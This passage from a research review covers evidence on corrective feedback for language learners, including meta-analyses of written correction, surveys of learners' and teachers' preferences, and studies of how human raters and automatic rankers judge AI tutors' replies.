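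| Comprehensive | 19 | 0.34 (0.10 to 0.59) |

Every interval in the table lies above zero, which is hard to reconcile with Truscott's view that correction doesn't work. The effect was 0.71 on immediate tests and still 0.47 on the latest ones, so it seems to last. Several checks found little sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished. But the effect varied a lot between studies, and in eight of the original 52 the corrected students gained less than the control group.

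Truscott's best remaining evidence is that studies with more correction tend to report smaller effects. Kang and Han found this for writing, and Li found it for speech. If correction works, more of it should presumably help more. Truscott thinks that the brief studies got good results because they were artificial, and that the longer ones show what happens in real classes. But longer studies may also differ in other ways, such as correcting more kinds of error and testing freer writing, so the pattern does not show that additional correction is useless. The pattern matters for AI tutors because they may correct the same learner for months, and a single session with a researcher is a poor guide to the effects of doing so.

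Software could also change sustained correction. Truscott told Mohebbi that computers are good at tracking each learner's errors and don't get tired, but he was sceptical about how much this would help. Brown, Liu and Norouzian's studies cannot show whether it would, because teachers or researchers did all the correcting.

### Direct or indirect?

The table shows almost no difference between direct feedback, which supplies the correct form, and indirect feedback, which only marks the error. Results vary more among individual experiments. Shintani and Ellis describe a 2010 experiment by John Bitchener and Ute Knoch in which both kinds worked equally well at first, but only direct feedback had a lasting effect. In a 2012 experiment by Catherine van Beuningen and colleagues, both kinds reduced errors outside grammar, but only direct feedback significantly improved grammatical accuracy.

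Other studies found no such advantage for direct feedback. In *The Effects of Error Feedback in Second Language Writing*, Liu (2008) found that direct feedback reduced errors in the next draft but not in a different paper, which is the pattern Truscott warned about. *Direct and indirect metalinguistic feedback* compared two classes that wrote four essays each, one with direct feedback on its errors and the other with indirect metalinguistic feedback. The classes did not differ significantly overall in how accurately they used articles.

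Like prompts in speech, indirect feedback depends on what the learner already knows, although a writer has more time to remember the word or look it up. But Truscott cites an experiment in which learners who knew exactly where an error was could not usually work out what was wrong. Direct feedback is the safer choice, at least for beginners.

### Focused or comprehensive?

Focused feedback has a clearer advantage in the table, at 0.70 against 0.34, although the intervals overlap. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Kao and Wible also found an advantage for focused feedback, with effects of 0.76 on immediate tests and 0.80 on delayed ones, and concluded that comprehensive feedback was ineffective. Kao's later meta-analysis with Reynolds, *A Research Synthesis of Unfocused Feedback Studies in the L2 Writing Classroom* (2022), pooled 34 studies and found that comprehensive feedback was effective on immediate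 tests and had even larger effects on delayed ones. Only 12 of the studies provided data for delayed tests.

Focused feedback may well be easier to learn from. A learner corrected five times on the article "a" is more likely to spot the pattern than one corrected once on each of five different features. Shintani and Ellis cite a master's thesis in which the teacher started with one grammatical feature and gradually added more, and the feedback became less effective as the number grew.

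The comparison is not quite fair, however, because researchers usually judge focused feedback by the error type it corrects and comprehensive feedback by errors of many types. Suppose a learner makes ten kinds of error. Focused feedback with an effect of 0.70 on her articles may leave the other nine unchanged, so comprehensive feedback with an effect of 0.34 across all ten could improve her writing more. Focused feedback may also look good partly because researchers so often focus on articles, for which Brown, Liu and Norouzian found an effect of 0.58, compared with 0.30 for a mixture of errors.

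Truscott adds that most of the focused studies in Kao and Wible's analysis used writing tasks designed around the chosen form, then tested students with the same kind of task. He also thinks a 2021 replication of Bitchener and Knoch's work by Monika Ekiert and Kristen di Gennaro shows that the narrow focus made the original feedback look far more successful than it was. Even so, he finds focused feedback the most interesting option, and told Mohebbi that it might be appropriate if researchers could identify types of error that respond to correction.

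### With or without an explanation?

Direct feedback with an explanation has the largest effect in the table, 0.72, compared with 0.45 for direct feedback alone. The experiment by Shintani and Ellis suggests why an explanation might help and why its benefits might not last.

The participants were low-intermediate students of English at an American university, most of them speakers of Arabic or Chinese. The study examined their use of "a" or "an" to introduce something new to the reader, as in "There was a tall girl standing in front of me". One class of 15 received direct feedback on articles, a class of 13 received an explanation, and two smaller classes, totaling 15 students, received neither.

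Everyone began by writing a story from six pictures in 20 minutes. They also took a test that involved correcting 16 faulty sentences, six of them with errors in "a" or "an". Two days later, the direct feedback class spent five minutes looking at their stories with the correct articles written in. In the other class, the researcher read out a handout on articles, then gave the students five minutes to look for errors in their own uncorrected stories. All the students then rewrote the story without seeing the original, and wrote a new one. Two weeks later, they wrote a third story and repeated the test.

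Shintani and Ellis scored each story by dividing the number of correct uses of "a" or "an" by the sum of the places that needed one and the places where the student wrongly added one. A student who got six out of ten places right and added two unnecessary articles would score 6 / (10 + 2), or 50%. Counting the unnecessary articles prevents students from getting a high score by putting "a" everywhere.

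The students with the explanation used articles significantly more accurately in both the rewritten story and the new one. In the new story they also outperformed the control group by a wide margin, equivalent to about *d* = 1.25. Two weeks later, their accuracy in the stories had fallen almost to its starting level, although they still did better than before on the sentence correction test. They seem to have remembered the rule but stopped applying it when they were busy telling a story. The students with direct feedback did not improve significantly on any measure.

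Six other students read their stories on a screen that tracked their eye movements, and then discussed what they had been thinking. The three with direct feedback looked at the corrections about as much as the three with the explanation looked at their errors. But none of the three with direct feedback could explain the rule clearly, and one thought that "a" and "the" were interchangeable. The other three could explain it, although one applied it to people and not to objects. This complicates the idea from the research on speech that learners mainly need to notice a correction, because the students with direct feedback noticed the corrections but didn't understand them.

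The experiment is weaker evidence against direct feedback than it looks. The explanation class differed significantly only from the control group, not from the direct feedback class. Several students in the direct feedback class had only one or two corrections to learn from, while everyone in the explanation class heard the whole rule. The handout was also more like a short grammar lesson than a response to students' errors. In an earlier experiment by Ellis and others, Japanese university students improved on the same sentence test after direct feedback. Shintani and Ellis suggest that those students had more experience of learning grammar rules, so they may have been able to work out the explanation themselves.

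Explanation also helps little where there is no rule to explain. *Feedback on English as an Additional Language Students' Writing* (de Paula, 2023), a review of 48 studies, describes one in which Guo and Barrot compared direct correction with explanation for Chinese learners of English. Both helped with past tense verbs and prepositions, but direct correction worked better for irregular verbs. An explanation can teach our learner that "yesterday" calls for the past tense, but she has to be given the form "went" because no rule derives it from "go".

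### Ten results from one experiment

*Meta-analysis of second language research with complex research designs* (Norouzian and Bui, 2023) uses the same experiment to show why most meta-analyses in this field overstate the certainty of their results. Each of the two feedback classes wrote three stories, and comparing each set of stories with the control group's gives six effect sizes. The sentence test, which everyone took twice, adds four more. A classic meta-analysis can treat these ten results as if they came from ten separate experiments.

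The results all come from the same few students, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent results. If the control group happened to perform unusually badly, for example, direct feedback and explanation would both look more effective than they are.

If a meta-analyst ignores the correlation between results from the same study, the final confidence interval will tend to be too narrow. Norouzian and Bui worked with 245 effect sizes from 35 studies, an average of seven per study. If seven results are independent and each has sampling variance *V* (the square of its standard error), their average has variance *V* / 7, or 0.14*V*. If every pair has a correlation of *r*, the variance is *V*(1 + 6*r*) / 7. Norouzian and Bui assume a correlation of 0.6, which gives 0.66*V*. The standard error of that study's average is then about 2.1 times the one the classic method gives.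 Accounting for the correlation need not widen the final confidence interval by the same factor, because differences between studies also add uncertainty.

Brown, Liu and Norouzian reduced this problem by averaging the results within each study and allowing for their correlation. It is harder to fix in comparisons between kinds of feedback. The numbers of studies listed for each kind, from direct feedback to direct feedback with explanation, add up to 84, but there were only 50 studies. Many studies are therefore counted under more than one kind, and a standard test that treats the kinds as independent can give the wrong answer.

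When a single study compares direct and indirect feedback with the same control group, chance variation in that group's scores cancels out of the difference between them, so the comparison may be more precise than the classic method implies. When the difference comes mostly from separate studies, it may instead reflect their learners, tests or target forms. A ranking that mixes both kinds of evidence could overstate the certainty of some differences and understate that of others.

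Norouzian and Bui propose a model that allows for these correlations and for differences in study design. They used it to examine how the effect of correction varies with learners' proficiency. For intermediate learners, the long-term gain from correction was between 0.36 and 0.73, so there is still evidence that correction helps them under the stricter method. The estimates for beginners and advanced learners were too imprecise to conclude much from.

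They did not use the model to rank kinds of feedback, so the 0.27 advantage of direct feedback with an explanation over direct feedback alone comes from the less reliable kind of comparison. That advantage is a reason for an AI tutor to try adding a short explanation when there is a rule to explain, but it would be a weak basis for rewarding explanations every time.

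## What correction do learners and teachers say they want?

Researchers have mostly used questionnaires, sometimes followed by interviews, to study which corrections people want, so their results concern stated preferences rather than learning. In most surveys, learners want a lot of correction and like to know clearly what they got wrong, while teachers prefer to correct less and more gently.

### Learners and teachers of Chinese

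In a 2023 survey at two universities in southern China, 328 foreign students and 46 teachers of Chinese rated replies to three errors, one each in grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. For each error they saw a sample of all six moves in Lyster and Ranta's classification. They rated every reply from 1 (strong dislike) to 4 (strong liking), so 2.5 is the midpoint. The averages were:

| Move | Students: grammar | Students: pronunciation | Students: vocabulary | Teachers: grammar | Teachers: pronunciation | Teachers: vocabulary |
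|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.26 | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.67 |
| Metalinguistic clue | 3.17 | 3.37 | 3.13 | 2.54 | 2.83 | 2.48 |
| Recast | 3.27 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 3.20 |
| Clarification request | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 | 2.41 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Elicitation | 2.62 | 2.63 | 2.67 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Repetition | 2.59 | 2.51 | 2.52 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.65 |

Overall, students favoured explicit correction and metalinguistic clues, while teachers favoured recasts. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether to tell learners openly that they made a mistake. Their ratings of explicit correction and metalinguistic clues differed by 0.54 to 0.70 points, but their ratings of recasts were much closer. For the grammar error, students rated the recast above every other reply, and slightly higher than teachers did. Teachers rated recasts significantly higher than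 students did for the other two errors, but by 0.23 points at most.

The students liked clues, but that doesn't show they wanted to work out the answer themselves. The sample clue for the pronunciation error was that the word takes the third tone, which nearly gives the answer away.

The researchers also interviewed 14 of the students and eight of the teachers. Eleven students said explicit feedback showed them immediately what was wrong and where, and gave them the right form or an explanation. Ten found less explicit feedback confusing. One said she could repeat herself many times after a clarification request and still not know whether the teacher was pointing out an error. Some students thought a teacher with a full class has no time to prompt everyone.

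All eight teachers said that correction should protect students' confidence. One liked explicit correction least because students who keep hearing that they are wrong may lose confidence in speaking. But five of the students found implicit correction more embarrassing than explicit correction because it exposed them to the whole class. Three students added that explicit correction has to be friendly.

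Seven of the teachers preferred implicit feedback, arguing that it gives students a chance to find and correct their own errors. That is a good argument for prompts, but not for recasts, which the teachers rated higher than any prompt.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Miranda-Calderón (2013), in *EFL learner and teacher perspectives on corrective feedback*, found a sharper split between pupils and teachers at two secondary schools in Santiago, Chile. She asked 247 pupils and 12 teachers to choose one response to "he have a car". Among the pupils, 41% chose explicit correction, 33% a prompt and 21% a recast. Eight of the teachers chose the recast, three the prompt and one explicit correction. For errors in pronunciation and vocabulary, about 60% of pupils wanted explicit correction and about 10% wanted a prompt.

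The teachers may have chosen recasts to suit the classroom rather than because they think recasts work best. In interviews, teachers at both schools called prompts the most effective type of feedback. They used recasts because recasts are quick, don't interrupt the speaker and keep the attention of the rest of the class, which had about 45 pupils at one of the schools. Teachers might well want an AI tutor to correct differently, since it has no class to manage.

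*EFL Students' Attitudes to Oral Corrective Feedback in Two Different Contexts* (Roothooft, 2025) surveyed 213 university students in Spain and 261 in Algeria and found more mixed preferences. The students rated seven replies to "Last weekend I watch a film with my friends". In both countries, more than 80% rated "You need to use the past tense" as quite good or very good. Among the Algerians, 59% rated a recast that continued the conversation ("Oh, you watched a film. Which one?") as very good, compared with only 38.5% of the Spaniards. Twenty percent of the Algerians and 10% of the Spaniards rated explicit correction ("No, not watch, watched") as bad.

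"You need to use the past tense" is a prompt, and so is elicitation ("Last weekend I…?"). Elicitation was rated quite good or very good by 78% of the Spaniards and 67% of the Algerians, so these students clearly didn't just want the answer. But 44% of the Spaniards and 55% of the Algerians called it bad when the teacher repeated the error with stress ("I WATCH a film?"). Roothooft notes that learners in earlier studies found such repetitions hard to interpret. Perhaps learners most want to know what the problem is, whether or not the teacher then solves it for them.

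Some learners prefer to correct themselves. Kartchava (2016), in *Learners' Beliefs About Corrective Feedback in the Language Classroom*, describes a study of seven Australian learners of Japanese who wanted time to find the right form instead of hearing a recast. She also describes a survey in Egypt in which 175 learners of French preferred prompts, while their teachers preferred recasts. Teachers seem to prefer recasts more consistently across countries than learners prefer any one type of correction.

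### How much, when and from whom?

Learners and teachers disagree most about how much to correct. Kartchava reports two large surveys by Renate Schulz. In the United States, 90% of 824 language students welcomed correction of their spoken errors, but 70% of the 92 teachers did not think it important. In Colombia, 97% of 607 students believed in correction, but 61% of their 122 teachers did not. When Roothooft asked students how often they wanted correction, 68% of the Spanish students and 57% of the Algerian students answered "always".

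*Targets and Sources of Oral Corrective Feedback* (Ha and Nguyen, 2021) found from 236 questionnaires that secondary school students in Vietnam wanted correction of errors that didn't stop anyone from understanding them. The 24 teachers interviewed were more selective about which errors to correct. Because the country's school exams mainly test grammar and vocabulary, some teachers felt torn between their own aims and what students needed to pass.

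Not every group of learners wants constant correction. In a survey by Shawn Loewen and colleagues at an American university, 81% of English speakers learning other languages favoured correction, but learners of English, most of them Korean or Chinese speakers, were strongly averse to it. Kartchava surveyed 197 college students in Montreal and 224 in St Petersburg, and concluded that both groups wanted correction only for errors that recur or block understanding. But she based this on a factor analysis, which shows which answers tend to go together rather than how many learners agreed with each statement. She also grouped a statement that teachers should address every spoken error under the importance of correction. Her results are therefore weak evidence that these students wanted less correction than others.

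Learners disagree more about timing. Half of the students interviewed in China, and most of those interviewed in Chile, wanted to finish speaking before the teacher corrected them. In another Vietnamese survey, students liked immediate correction, but their teachers worried about interrupting them and hurting their feelings.

Most learners want a teacher to correct them. Ha and Nguyen found that students preferred this to correcting themselves or each other, even though they believed self-correction was effective for learning. A rater who picks the reply she likes may therefore not be picking the one she thinks would teach her most.

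These surveys compared correction by teachers, by classmates and by learners themselves, so they don't show what learners would want from an AI tutor. Some of the learners' reasons might still be relevant. One student in China distrusted classmates' corrections because classmates make mistakes too, an objection that wouldn't apply to accurate software. Embarrassment in front of a class would also matter less in a private conversation.

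### Proficiency, anxiety and habit

More proficient learners seem to be more open to prompts. Roothooft cites an Iranian study by Shiva Kaivanpanah and colleagues in which more proficient learners liked prompts more than weaker learners did, while weaker learners felt a greater need for explicit feedback. This fits the experiments on spoken correction. But in Yang's survey of learners of Chinese, beginners and intermediate learners did not differ in how they wanted teachers to correct grammar. Kartchava found that more proficient learners attached more importance to correction, but proficiency accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

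Learners can want correction and still find it uncomfortable. Roothooft asked students how they felt when a teacher corrected them immediately. Many said they were often grateful (62% in Spain and 48% in Algeria), but some said they sometimes froze up (38% in Spain and 26% in Algeria). The Spanish students were also more likely to want correction all the time. This comparison between countries doesn't show whether the more anxious students within each country wanted less correction. But it does suggest that a learner could sincerely ask a tutor to correct everything and then rate the tutor poorly for doing so.

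Learners may also prefer the kind of correction they are used to. The pupils Miranda-Calderón interviewed at a private bilingual school in Chile preferred recasts, which their teachers used most, and said they always recognised them as corrections. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because most of the pupils interviewed at the other school in the study wanted explicit correction even though their teachers seldom gave it. Some of these pupils said they missed recasts because the classroom was noisy or they didn't notice any difference from what they had said.

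Roothooft suggests that Algerian students may like recasts because they are used to lessons in which the teacher provides the model. She had no interviews to test this and did not measure proficiency, which could also explain the difference between the countries. If habit does shape preferences, preference labels will partly reflect how raters' own teachers corrected them. Preferences may also shift as learners get used to AI tutors. The review chapter *Teachers’ and Students’ Beliefs and Perspectives about Corrective Feedback* (2021) also treats beliefs about correction as changing with the situation.

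### Do learners want every written error marked?

Learners and teachers agree more about the value of correcting writing than about the value of correcting speech. In Schulz's American survey, 93% of students and 97% of teachers thought feedback on written errors was important, although the same teachers mostly saw little need to correct speech. Nanni and Black, in *Student and teacher preferences in written corrective feedback*, also describe broad agreement that written correction matters, but no such agreement on how to do it.

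Learners tend to want comprehensive feedback. In *Written corrective feedback* (2010), Amrhein and Nassaji asked 33 learners of English and 31 teachers what amount and type of correction they found useful, and the learners did not want feedback limited to one or two kinds of error. In a later survey, Chinese students also preferred comprehensive feedback, while teachers preferred focused feedback. Focused feedback has the larger average effect in experiments on writing, although the comparison isn't quite fair. A student who has to hand in an essay has a good reason to want every error marked, even if she would learn more from having only a few marked.

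It is less clear whether learners want teachers to write in the correction. Marlowe and Asaba (2025), in *Student Perceptions of Written Corrective Feedback in an Online Environment*, asked students about feedback they had received. Thirty-six first-year students at a Japanese university wrote a paragraph, and their teacher highlighted problems with codes that opened a short explanation, added general comments and then spoke to each student individually. The students who gave interviews valued specific feedback and the conversations with the teacher. Marlowe and Asaba call the specific feedback "direct", but a code such as "Plur" for a plural error still leaves the student to write the correction, which is closer to the usual definition of metalinguistic feedback. The students may have wanted to know exactly what to fix without necessarily wanting the teacher to fix it.

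Only four students gave interviews, and the teacher, who was also one of the researchers, had chosen them partly for their diligence. Even they had trouble with the feedback. One responded to a note about a missing article by adding "a" where the sentence needed "the". Another didn't know that the general comments existed until the interviewer showed her. The whole group's revisions suggest that specific feedback was easier to use, though they don't measure learning. The stronger of the two classes dealt fully with 75% of the codes but only 43% of the comments, and the weaker class with 64% and 28%.

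### From a questionnaire to a choice between replies

In most surveys, learners judge corrections they have only read about. A learner who sees the recast "Ah, she went to work yesterday" printed below the error can hardly miss the correction, but she might miss it in a conversation. When she reads the prompt "You need the past tense", she doesn't have to come up with "went" while someone waits. She therefore judges both types of correction without experiencing the main drawback of either.

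Researchers also use the same name for different replies. Roothooft points out that learners liked metalinguistic feedback in two earlier surveys, but that both used the term for an explicit correction followed by an explanation. In her own survey, it meant a clue that withheld the answer. Learners in several countries may like "metalinguistic feedback", but a developer can't conclude from this whether a tutor should give the answer. Roothooft also criticises Kartchava's questionnaire for describing recasts and prompts without examples, since learners may have imagined different replies.

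Small differences in wording can also affect answers. In the recast option in Miranda-Calderón's questionnaire, the teacher says "he has a car" but "without telling me she/he is correcting me", which makes the recast sound slightly underhand. The prompt option was "could you say that again?", followed by its benefit, "so that I can correct myself". A third of the pupils chose this prompt, but only 7% chose a clarification request when a later question offered four kinds of prompt for a grammar error. Many pupils probably liked the idea of correcting themselves more than being asked to repeat what they had said. Ha and Nguyen cite a related point from Li's (2017) *Teacher and learner beliefs about corrective feedback*, that extreme words such as "all" or "only" in a statement may influence how people rate it.

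Even a well-written questionnaire may not predict which of two replies a learner would choose. In the survey on Chinese, students' average ratings of the recast, the explicit correction and the metalinguistic clue for the grammar error were all within 0.10 points of each other, too close to give much idea of which reply students would prefer in a direct comparison.

A learner can also say that she wants more correction without considering what she would give up for it. Suppose she makes four errors while telling a tutor about her holiday. She may have answered "always" on a questionnaire and still prefer a reply that corrects one error and asks what happened next over a reply that corrects all four. The pupils in Chile said that they wanted teachers to correct every mistake, but most of those interviewed also disliked interruptions. To find out which matters more to them, researchers would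 have to show them actual replies, as developers do when they ask raters to compare AI tutors.

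## What do raters reward when they compare AI tutors' replies?

In several studies, raters judged actual replies from tutors. The raters were mostly teachers or paid annotators, and only one study compared their judgements with any measure of learning. Raters seem to reward polish and clear explanations. It is much harder to tell whether they also reward a tutor for giving the answer, because replies that withhold it often differ in spelling, tone and length as well.

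### Why did the human teacher win in 2022 and lose in 2023?

Two tests used the same collection of real one-on-one English lessons taught by text chat. In the earlier test, described in *The AI Teacher Test*, Tack and Piech (2022) picked 52 moments when the teacher was drawing out or supporting the student's understanding, and had two AI models reply in the teacher's place. The models were GPT-3 and Blender, a chatbot whose training included conversations meant to teach it empathy.

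Tack and Piech recruited 120 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each rater saw a short extract from a lesson and two possible replies, then said which reply a teacher was more likely to have written, which showed more understanding of the student, and which helped the student more.

To turn these choices into scores, Tack and Piech used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a strength *α*. Leaving aside a term for the order of presentation, the chance that a rater prefers reply *i* to reply *j* is

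1 / (1 + e^−(*αᵢ* − *αⱼ*)).

Two equally strong replies each have a 50% chance of being preferred. On helpfulness, the human teacher scored on average 0.75 higher than Blender and 0.93 higher than GPT-3, so raters would prefer the teacher's reply in about 68% of comparisons with Blender and 72% of those with GPT-3.

Raters did not always prefer the teacher's reply. In one lesson, the student correctly filled a gap with "excitement". The teacher wrote "ok good!" and set another gap to fill, while Blender's reply began "Excitement is a good one!" and ended by asking for more examples. The helpfulness scores were 1.52 for Blender and −0.61 for the teacher, which implies that about 89% of raters would choose Blender's reply. But the student had made no error, so neither reply was corrective feedback.

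A year later, *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) turned the test into a competition. Eight teams submitted AI replies for 273 moments from the lessons. The organisers used automatic measures to choose the best three systems, then asked people to compare those systems' replies with each other and with the teacher's real reply. Three raters judged each of the six possible pairs for every moment, making 4,914 comparisons in total. The organisers again recruited raters through Prolific, but this time all 298 were native English speakers working in education or training.

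These raters ranked the human teacher below all three AI systems. They ranked NAISTeacher first, a system that a team led from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan had built on GPT-3.5. Its average rank for helpfulness was 1.87, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, compared with 3.09 for the teacher (Vasselli, Vasselli and colleagues, 2023, *NAISTeacher*). Raters also ranked NAISTeacher's replies as more likely to come from a teacher than the replies a teacher had actually written (2.16 against 3.11).

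Tack and colleagues suggest that the result changed because the raters were different. Some of the education workers commented that the teacher's typos, spelling mistakes and lower-case letters looked unprofessional. This may well have affected their ratings, but the teachers in the 2022 test wrote in the same kind of chat, and the raters in that test still preferred their replies.

The AI systems had also improved. In 2022, GPT-3 received a brief prompt telling it to be polite, helpful, professional, on topic and correct. The 2023 teams had newer models and more than five weeks to refine their prompts before the final round. Stronger competition could explain why the teacher lost, even if the two groups of raters had the same tastes. Researchers could test this by correcting the teacher's typos and showing the same replies to both kinds of rater.

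The 2023 result could reflect a dislike of prompts or a dislike of terse, untidy messages, and the competition can't separate the two. The organisers favoured test items in which the teacher was eliciting an answer or helping the student towards one. A typical teacher's reply was "And when the battery is full, you need to ____", with "disconnect it" in brackets as a clue to the meaning. But the AI systems could also ask questions and give hints, and the organisers ranked the replies by who wrote them rather than by what kind of move they made. The raters also saw no more than about 100 words of each lesson, so they may not have known what the teacher was trying to practise.

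### An automatic ranker that favoured complete answers

The winning team did find a preference for replies that give the answer, but in software rather than in people. NAISTeacher generated several replies to each message and submitted the one that DialogRPT, a set of models trained on data from the discussion site Reddit, scored highest. One of these models predicts which reply will get the most upvotes. DialogRPT therefore works somewhat like a reward model, but it was trained on data from Reddit users rather than from teachers or learners.

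Vasselli and colleagues found that DialogRPT often scored complete answers higher than replies that helped the student find the answer. In one lesson, a student was trying to write a sentence about coal power, and the teacher had just supplied the opening words, "Australia used". One AI reply gave the whole sentence and added "Keep going!", although the sentence was already complete. DialogRPT gave it 68.17. Another reply pointed out problems with the verb and the phrase "half Australia", then asked the student to try again. DialogRPT gave that one 50.34, so the system submitted the complete answer.

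This was not simply a preference for longer replies, since the complete answer was much shorter than the other. The team also tested for a length bias by adding a request for three to five sentences to two sets of model instructions. With one set, the average reply grew from 26 words to 42, but its score fell slightly, from 36.3 to 34.8. With the other, the replies also became longer without scoring higher.

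DialogRPT also influenced how the system wrote. The team put the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies from an early round into the model's instructions as examples of good and bad teaching. The "good" reply praised the student, changed "build" to "built", gave the full corrected sentence and moved on to hobbies. It also wrongly called "built" a present tense verb. The "bad" reply asked the student to think of examples of posh British accents. Instructions with these two examples produced 72 of the 273 replies the team submitted.

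The human raters then ranked NAISTeacher's replies as the most helpful, so they can't have objected strongly to whatever answers it gave away. But other prompts told the model to give hints, and the human rankings combine all the replies. DialogRPT is too crude to replace human raters. Tack and colleagues report that one team raised GPT-4's predicted upvote score from 0.40 to 0.52 by putting "teacher:" in front of every reply, and that another team got the best upvote score by answering "Hello" to everything.

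### Do teachers mark down hints?

*Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025), a study of written feedback, comes closer to separating the type of correction from how well it is worded. It distinguishes direct corrections, such as "Change 'eat' to 'ate'", from hints, such as "Change 'eat' to the past tense". Two of the researchers, both with experience teaching English, wrote comments on learners' errors, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, commented on the same errors. The researchers told the model where each error was and how to correct it, so the main difference was in the comments themselves.

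Four other English teachers, each with at least seven years' experience, rated the comments without knowing who or what had written them. The test set contained 197 errors.

| Source of the comments | Share that were hints | Average quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human teachers | 41% | 4.45 |
| GPT-4o in its own words (four versions) | 0–3% | 4.48–4.50 |
| GPT-4o filling in templates | 40% | 4.18 |

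The human comments and the comments in GPT-4o's own words received almost the same ratings, although only the human teachers often gave hints. If hints alone explained the gap of about 0.04 points on the five-point scale, each hint would lower a comment's rating by about 0.1 points. Hints could lower ratings more than this if the human comments were better in other ways, or they might not lower ratings at all. The averages can't show which is true because they compare sources of comments rather than hints with corrections.

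The lower score for templates had more to do with GPT-4o's choice of template than with hints. Its comments averaged 4.40 when it chose the right template, 3.51 when it chose the wrong one, and 2.88 when no template fitted and it should have said nothing. When GPT-4o wrote in its own words, it almost always gave the correction, although Coyne and colleagues had also encouraged it to give hints there and had shown it examples. Raters gave these comments high marks, so a developer going by the ratings would have had no reason to make GPT-4o give more hints.

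However, teachers do not necessarily correct errors in the way they rate most highly. Coyne and colleagues cite a study by Ferris, Hyland and Hyland in which teachers gave indirect feedback on 58.7% of errors that followed a general rule, but on only 33.6% of errors that did not. A rater may ask whether a comment is accurate and clear, but a teacher also has to decide whether the student could fix the error herself. A rater could therefore approve of "Change 'go' to 'went'" even when the learner knows the word "went" and only needed a reminder.

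### Teachers' ratings and students' likes

The same team later tested AI comments in a real course. For *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) collected 20,255 drafts from 1,899 university students of English. One system put the details of each error into a template, and two others had GPT-4o write the comment. Each student received comments from all three systems, on different essays. Students could press a like or dislike button, and four experienced teachers rated a sample of the comments.

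The teachers clearly preferred GPT-4o's comments to the template comments. In a balanced sample of 286 comments, the two GPT-4o systems averaged 4.51 and 4.36 out of 5, while the templates averaged 3.14. The template comments were about as accurate as those from the weaker GPT-4o system, and they nearly always told the student what to do. The teachers also judged more of them comprehensible. But only 28% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with 98% or 99% of the GPT-4o comments. The teachers therefore seem to have rewarded explanation, although the templates' stiff wording may also have lowered their ratings.

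Students distinguished much less between the comments. Likes made up 90% of their reactions to the template comments and 95% and 93% to the others. Teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 to comments that students liked and 3.83 to comments they disliked, but the difference was not statistically significant. Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers' ratings and students' reactions measure different things.

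That may be true, but the students' reactions are weak evidence for it. About half of the students never opened the feedback, and those who did reacted to only about 3% of the comments they viewed. Students gave only 45 dislikes in total, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between teachers' and students' opinions.

Students who explained why they disliked a comment always cited wrong information or badly placed highlighting. None complained that a comment had given away the answer. But the teachers judged that nearly all of GPT-4o's comments, and 84% of the template comments, contained a direct correction, so students had few hints to compare them with. The study also had no tests before and after the course, so it can't show which comments helped students learn.

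### The question affects the answer

Annotators will favour hints if their instructions tell them to. *FEAT* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of tutors' replies to students who had wrongly answered questions about an English text, so the mistakes were in reading comprehension rather than grammar. For each mistake, annotators ranked five replies: one from a person, one each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two from versions of the older model GPT-2.

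The annotators ranked replies by two criteria. A reply was "correct" if it gave specific and accurate information, and "revealing", despite the name, if it did not state the answer. Replies that met both criteria ranked highest, followed by those that were only "correct", then those that were only "revealing". An accurate hint therefore had to rank above an equally accurate answer, even if the annotators preferred the answer.

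Seo and colleagues do not describe the annotators or report which source ranked highest overall, but they give two examples. In one, a student had underestimated the yearly cost of college. GPT-4's reply told the student which other expenses to add up, and it ranked first. The human reply stated the total and ranked fourth. In the other example, GPT-3.5 ranked first and GPT-4 fourth. For a separate part of the dataset, the researchers had AI models write some replies with teaching criteria and others without, then automatically labelled those written with the criteria as better, without anyone comparing them.

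Google's raters for LearnLM also judged replies against teaching instructions, which could include not giving away the answer. The three education experts in *FeedEval* chose between AI comments on essays by how specific, helpful and valid they were. The researchers left out the criterion about revealing the answer because an essay has no single right answer. That reason makes sense for comments on a student's argument, but not for comments on a grammar error such as "Yesterday she go to work", where a tutor can give away the correction, "went".

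Recent comparisons of general AI tutors also depend on what the raters are shown. For *ConvoLearn* (2026), 31 certified teachers rated science lessons that AI tutors gave to a simulated student. The teachers read a definition of the teaching quality that each lesson was supposed to show, then rated the lesson's effectiveness from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 3.82, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3.56 and a small model trained on tutoring conversations at 3.49. The teachers rated whole conversations, so the scores don't show what they thought of any particular kind of reply.

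In Google's arena for Gemini, a language specialist complained about the AI giving answers. This suggests that at least some language teachers penalise answer-giving without being told to, but it is only one comment.

*EducationQ* (2025) provides the best evidence that experts can recognise effective AI teaching. Seven educators and one of the researchers read 50 pairs of conversations between AI tutors and simulated students. In each pair, one conversation had led to a learning gain and the other had not. The experts gave the successful tutors an average of 7.38 out of 10 and the unsuccessful ones 6.41. However, the simulated students were AI models answering difficult exam questions, and they may not learn as people do. None of the experts noticed a tutor giving away an answer, so they never had to choose between a tutor that did and one that did not.

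Developers can also train a model to suit experts' tastes. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, expert evaluators consistently preferred comments from a model trained on teachers' preferences over those from GPT-4o. This could have happened whether or not the teachers' preferences were good for students.

### Length, praise, agreement and confidence

Developers of general chatbots worry that raters reward long, flattering, agreeable or confident replies regardless of quality. These biases could easily affect ratings of language tutors too, but most of the comparisons described here did not test for them.

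Length might partly explain why the human teacher lost in the 2023 competition. The teachers' replies averaged 23 words. GPT-3.5's averaged 36 words when Vasselli and colleagues asked it for one reply, and 24 when they asked for three at once. Their system, NAISTeacher, submitted replies of both kinds. The competition did not compare long and short versions of the same reply. DialogRPT, an automatic ranker, showed no length bias, but that is little evidence about the human raters.

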